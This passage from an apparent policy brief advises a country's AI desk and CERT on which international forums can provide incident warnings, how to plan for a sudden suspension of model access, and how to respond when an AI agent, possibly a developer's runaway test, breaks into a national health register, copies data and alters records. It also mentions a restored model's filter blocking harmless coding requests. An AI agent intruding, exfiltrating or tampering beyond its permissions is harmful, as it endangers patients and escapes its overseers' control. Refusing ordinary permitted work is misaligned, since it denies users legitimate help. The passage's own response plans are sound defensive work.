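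The international network of institutes works on how to test models well and has no channel for emergency warnings. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Non-members can still offer native speakers for the next joint testing exercise.

The UN panel took about two months to publish its brief on the Hugging Face attack, which is quick for a committee but far too slow for a CERT. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance alongside the panel. The Dialogue includes all member states, and its meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It gives no access to models, but it is the only forum on the list where more than a hundred importing countries could jointly ask for a common rule on warnings. A developer would find a joint request harder to ignore than one from a single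 country.

Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization ask for more and were not designed for this problem. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and computing power among its partners. India joined in February 2026 and received access to Mythos a few months later, but there is no evidence that membership led to access, and Indian agencies had asked Anthropic directly. Membership gave no protection in June, when the order applied to every foreign national. A state with minerals to sell may still have good economic reasons to join Pax Silica.

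China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, offered Shanghai as its headquarters and promised to help the Global South build skills. The training would help a country that has trouble filling five posts. But a country can download Chinese open-weight models without joining, and the organisation has yet to show that it would pass on a warning about a Chinese developer's agent. Joining could also make American and British agencies more careful about what they share.

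The desk should therefore write to the developers and vendors first, then to the British institute, and send someone to the UN meetings if the foreign ministry has a spare seat. Whether to join either bloc is a decision about trade and diplomacy, and the desk should tell ministers plainly that joining would not get the CERT urgent warnings of incidents.

### If a model disappears overnight

The illustrative country should plan for a loss of model access like the one in June, with no notice and no known end. First, the operator of each critical service lists which model the service uses, which supplier provides it, and what the software does if the model becomes unavailable. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check model names, aliases and fallback settings, since a product may depend on a suspended model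 under another name.

Automatic fallback to another model is convenient but can be unsafe. If the tax agency's agent switched at 3 am, it would be running on a model that the desk had never tested. The desk can run its test letters on a substitute in advance. At least one substitute should be an open-weight model on a computer inside the country, because a future order could cover every American developer. This model may well be worse, but it only has to sort letters until the better one returns.

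Suppose the agent's model vanishes early on a Saturday in September 2027. The plan below is invented, and so are the figures that follow.

1. Within two hours, the CERT's duty officer confirms the loss with the reseller and calls every operator on the list that uses the model.
2. Before offices open, each operator switches to a tested substitute or to manual work. A substitute may read records and draft changes, but no operator may give it wider permissions to save time.
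3. On Monday the desk asks the developer and the foreign embassy what the order covers and who can apply for an exemption.
4. After five working days, the operators assume that the loss will be long. The tax agency extends its deadlines for taxpayers and moves clerks from other work.
5. When the model returns, the desk tests it again before the agent goes back to normal.

The last step is easy to skip once service returns, but it matters because the restored model may behave differently. Fable 5 returned in July with a new filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often than before, so software that had worked in early June could fail in July.

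The tax agency receives 1,200 letters a day, and its clerks can handle 500 of them without the agent. A suspension as long as the one in June would cover 12 working days and leave a backlog of 8,400 letters. If the agency could then clear 300 extra letters a day, it would need another 28 working days to catch up. The director should decide beforehand which letters cannot wait, such as those about a frozen bank account. The agency's yearly practice without the agent should be unannounced and last a full day, because two quiet hours would not show whether the clerks still remember the manual procedure.

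### If an AI agent attacks

Suppose that at 2 am, the account of a nurse on leave begins reading thousands of files in the national health register. The duty officer cannot tell whether a criminal, a spy or a developer's runaway test is behind it. She shouldn't wait to find out, because the first steps are the same in all three cases.

She phones the register's manager, who disables the account, ends its open sessions and cuts the register's outgoing connections. Hospitals continue with a read-only copy from the previous evening. The manager copies the logs and the server's memory to a separate machine before anyone restarts anything, because a restart can destroy evidence. The staff then change every password and access key that the nurse's account could reach and look for accounts created that night. An agent can try hundreds of stolen passwords in the time a person needs to try one, so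 closing only the first account may delay it by just a few minutes.

By 3 am the duty officer calls the emergency numbers of the large developers. She gives them the times, the internet addresses and the account name, and asks each to search its records, stop any matching agent and preserve the logs. If nobody answers within the hour, she calls the cloud company that owns the addresses and the CERT of the country where the company's computers are. The team should not try to break into the attacking machine, because it might belong to another victim.

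In the morning the desk warns the other registers about the method, and the data protection authority decides what to tell the patients. If a developer admits the agent was its own, the repair terms apply and its engineer joins the call. If none does, the CERT treats the case as a crime, and the police request the records through the usual legal channels, which may take months.

If a warning arrives 84 days late, cutting connections would achieve little, so the CERT should instead close the hole, search the old logs for other visits and assume that the data has been copied. If the agent changed any records, every backup made since its first visit may contain the changes, and restoring last week's copy could bring them back. The register should keep at least one older backup offline, and its staff should practise comparing it with the live records.

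The CERT should rehearse both plans once a year, and in one of the rehearsals nobody abroad should answer the phone.
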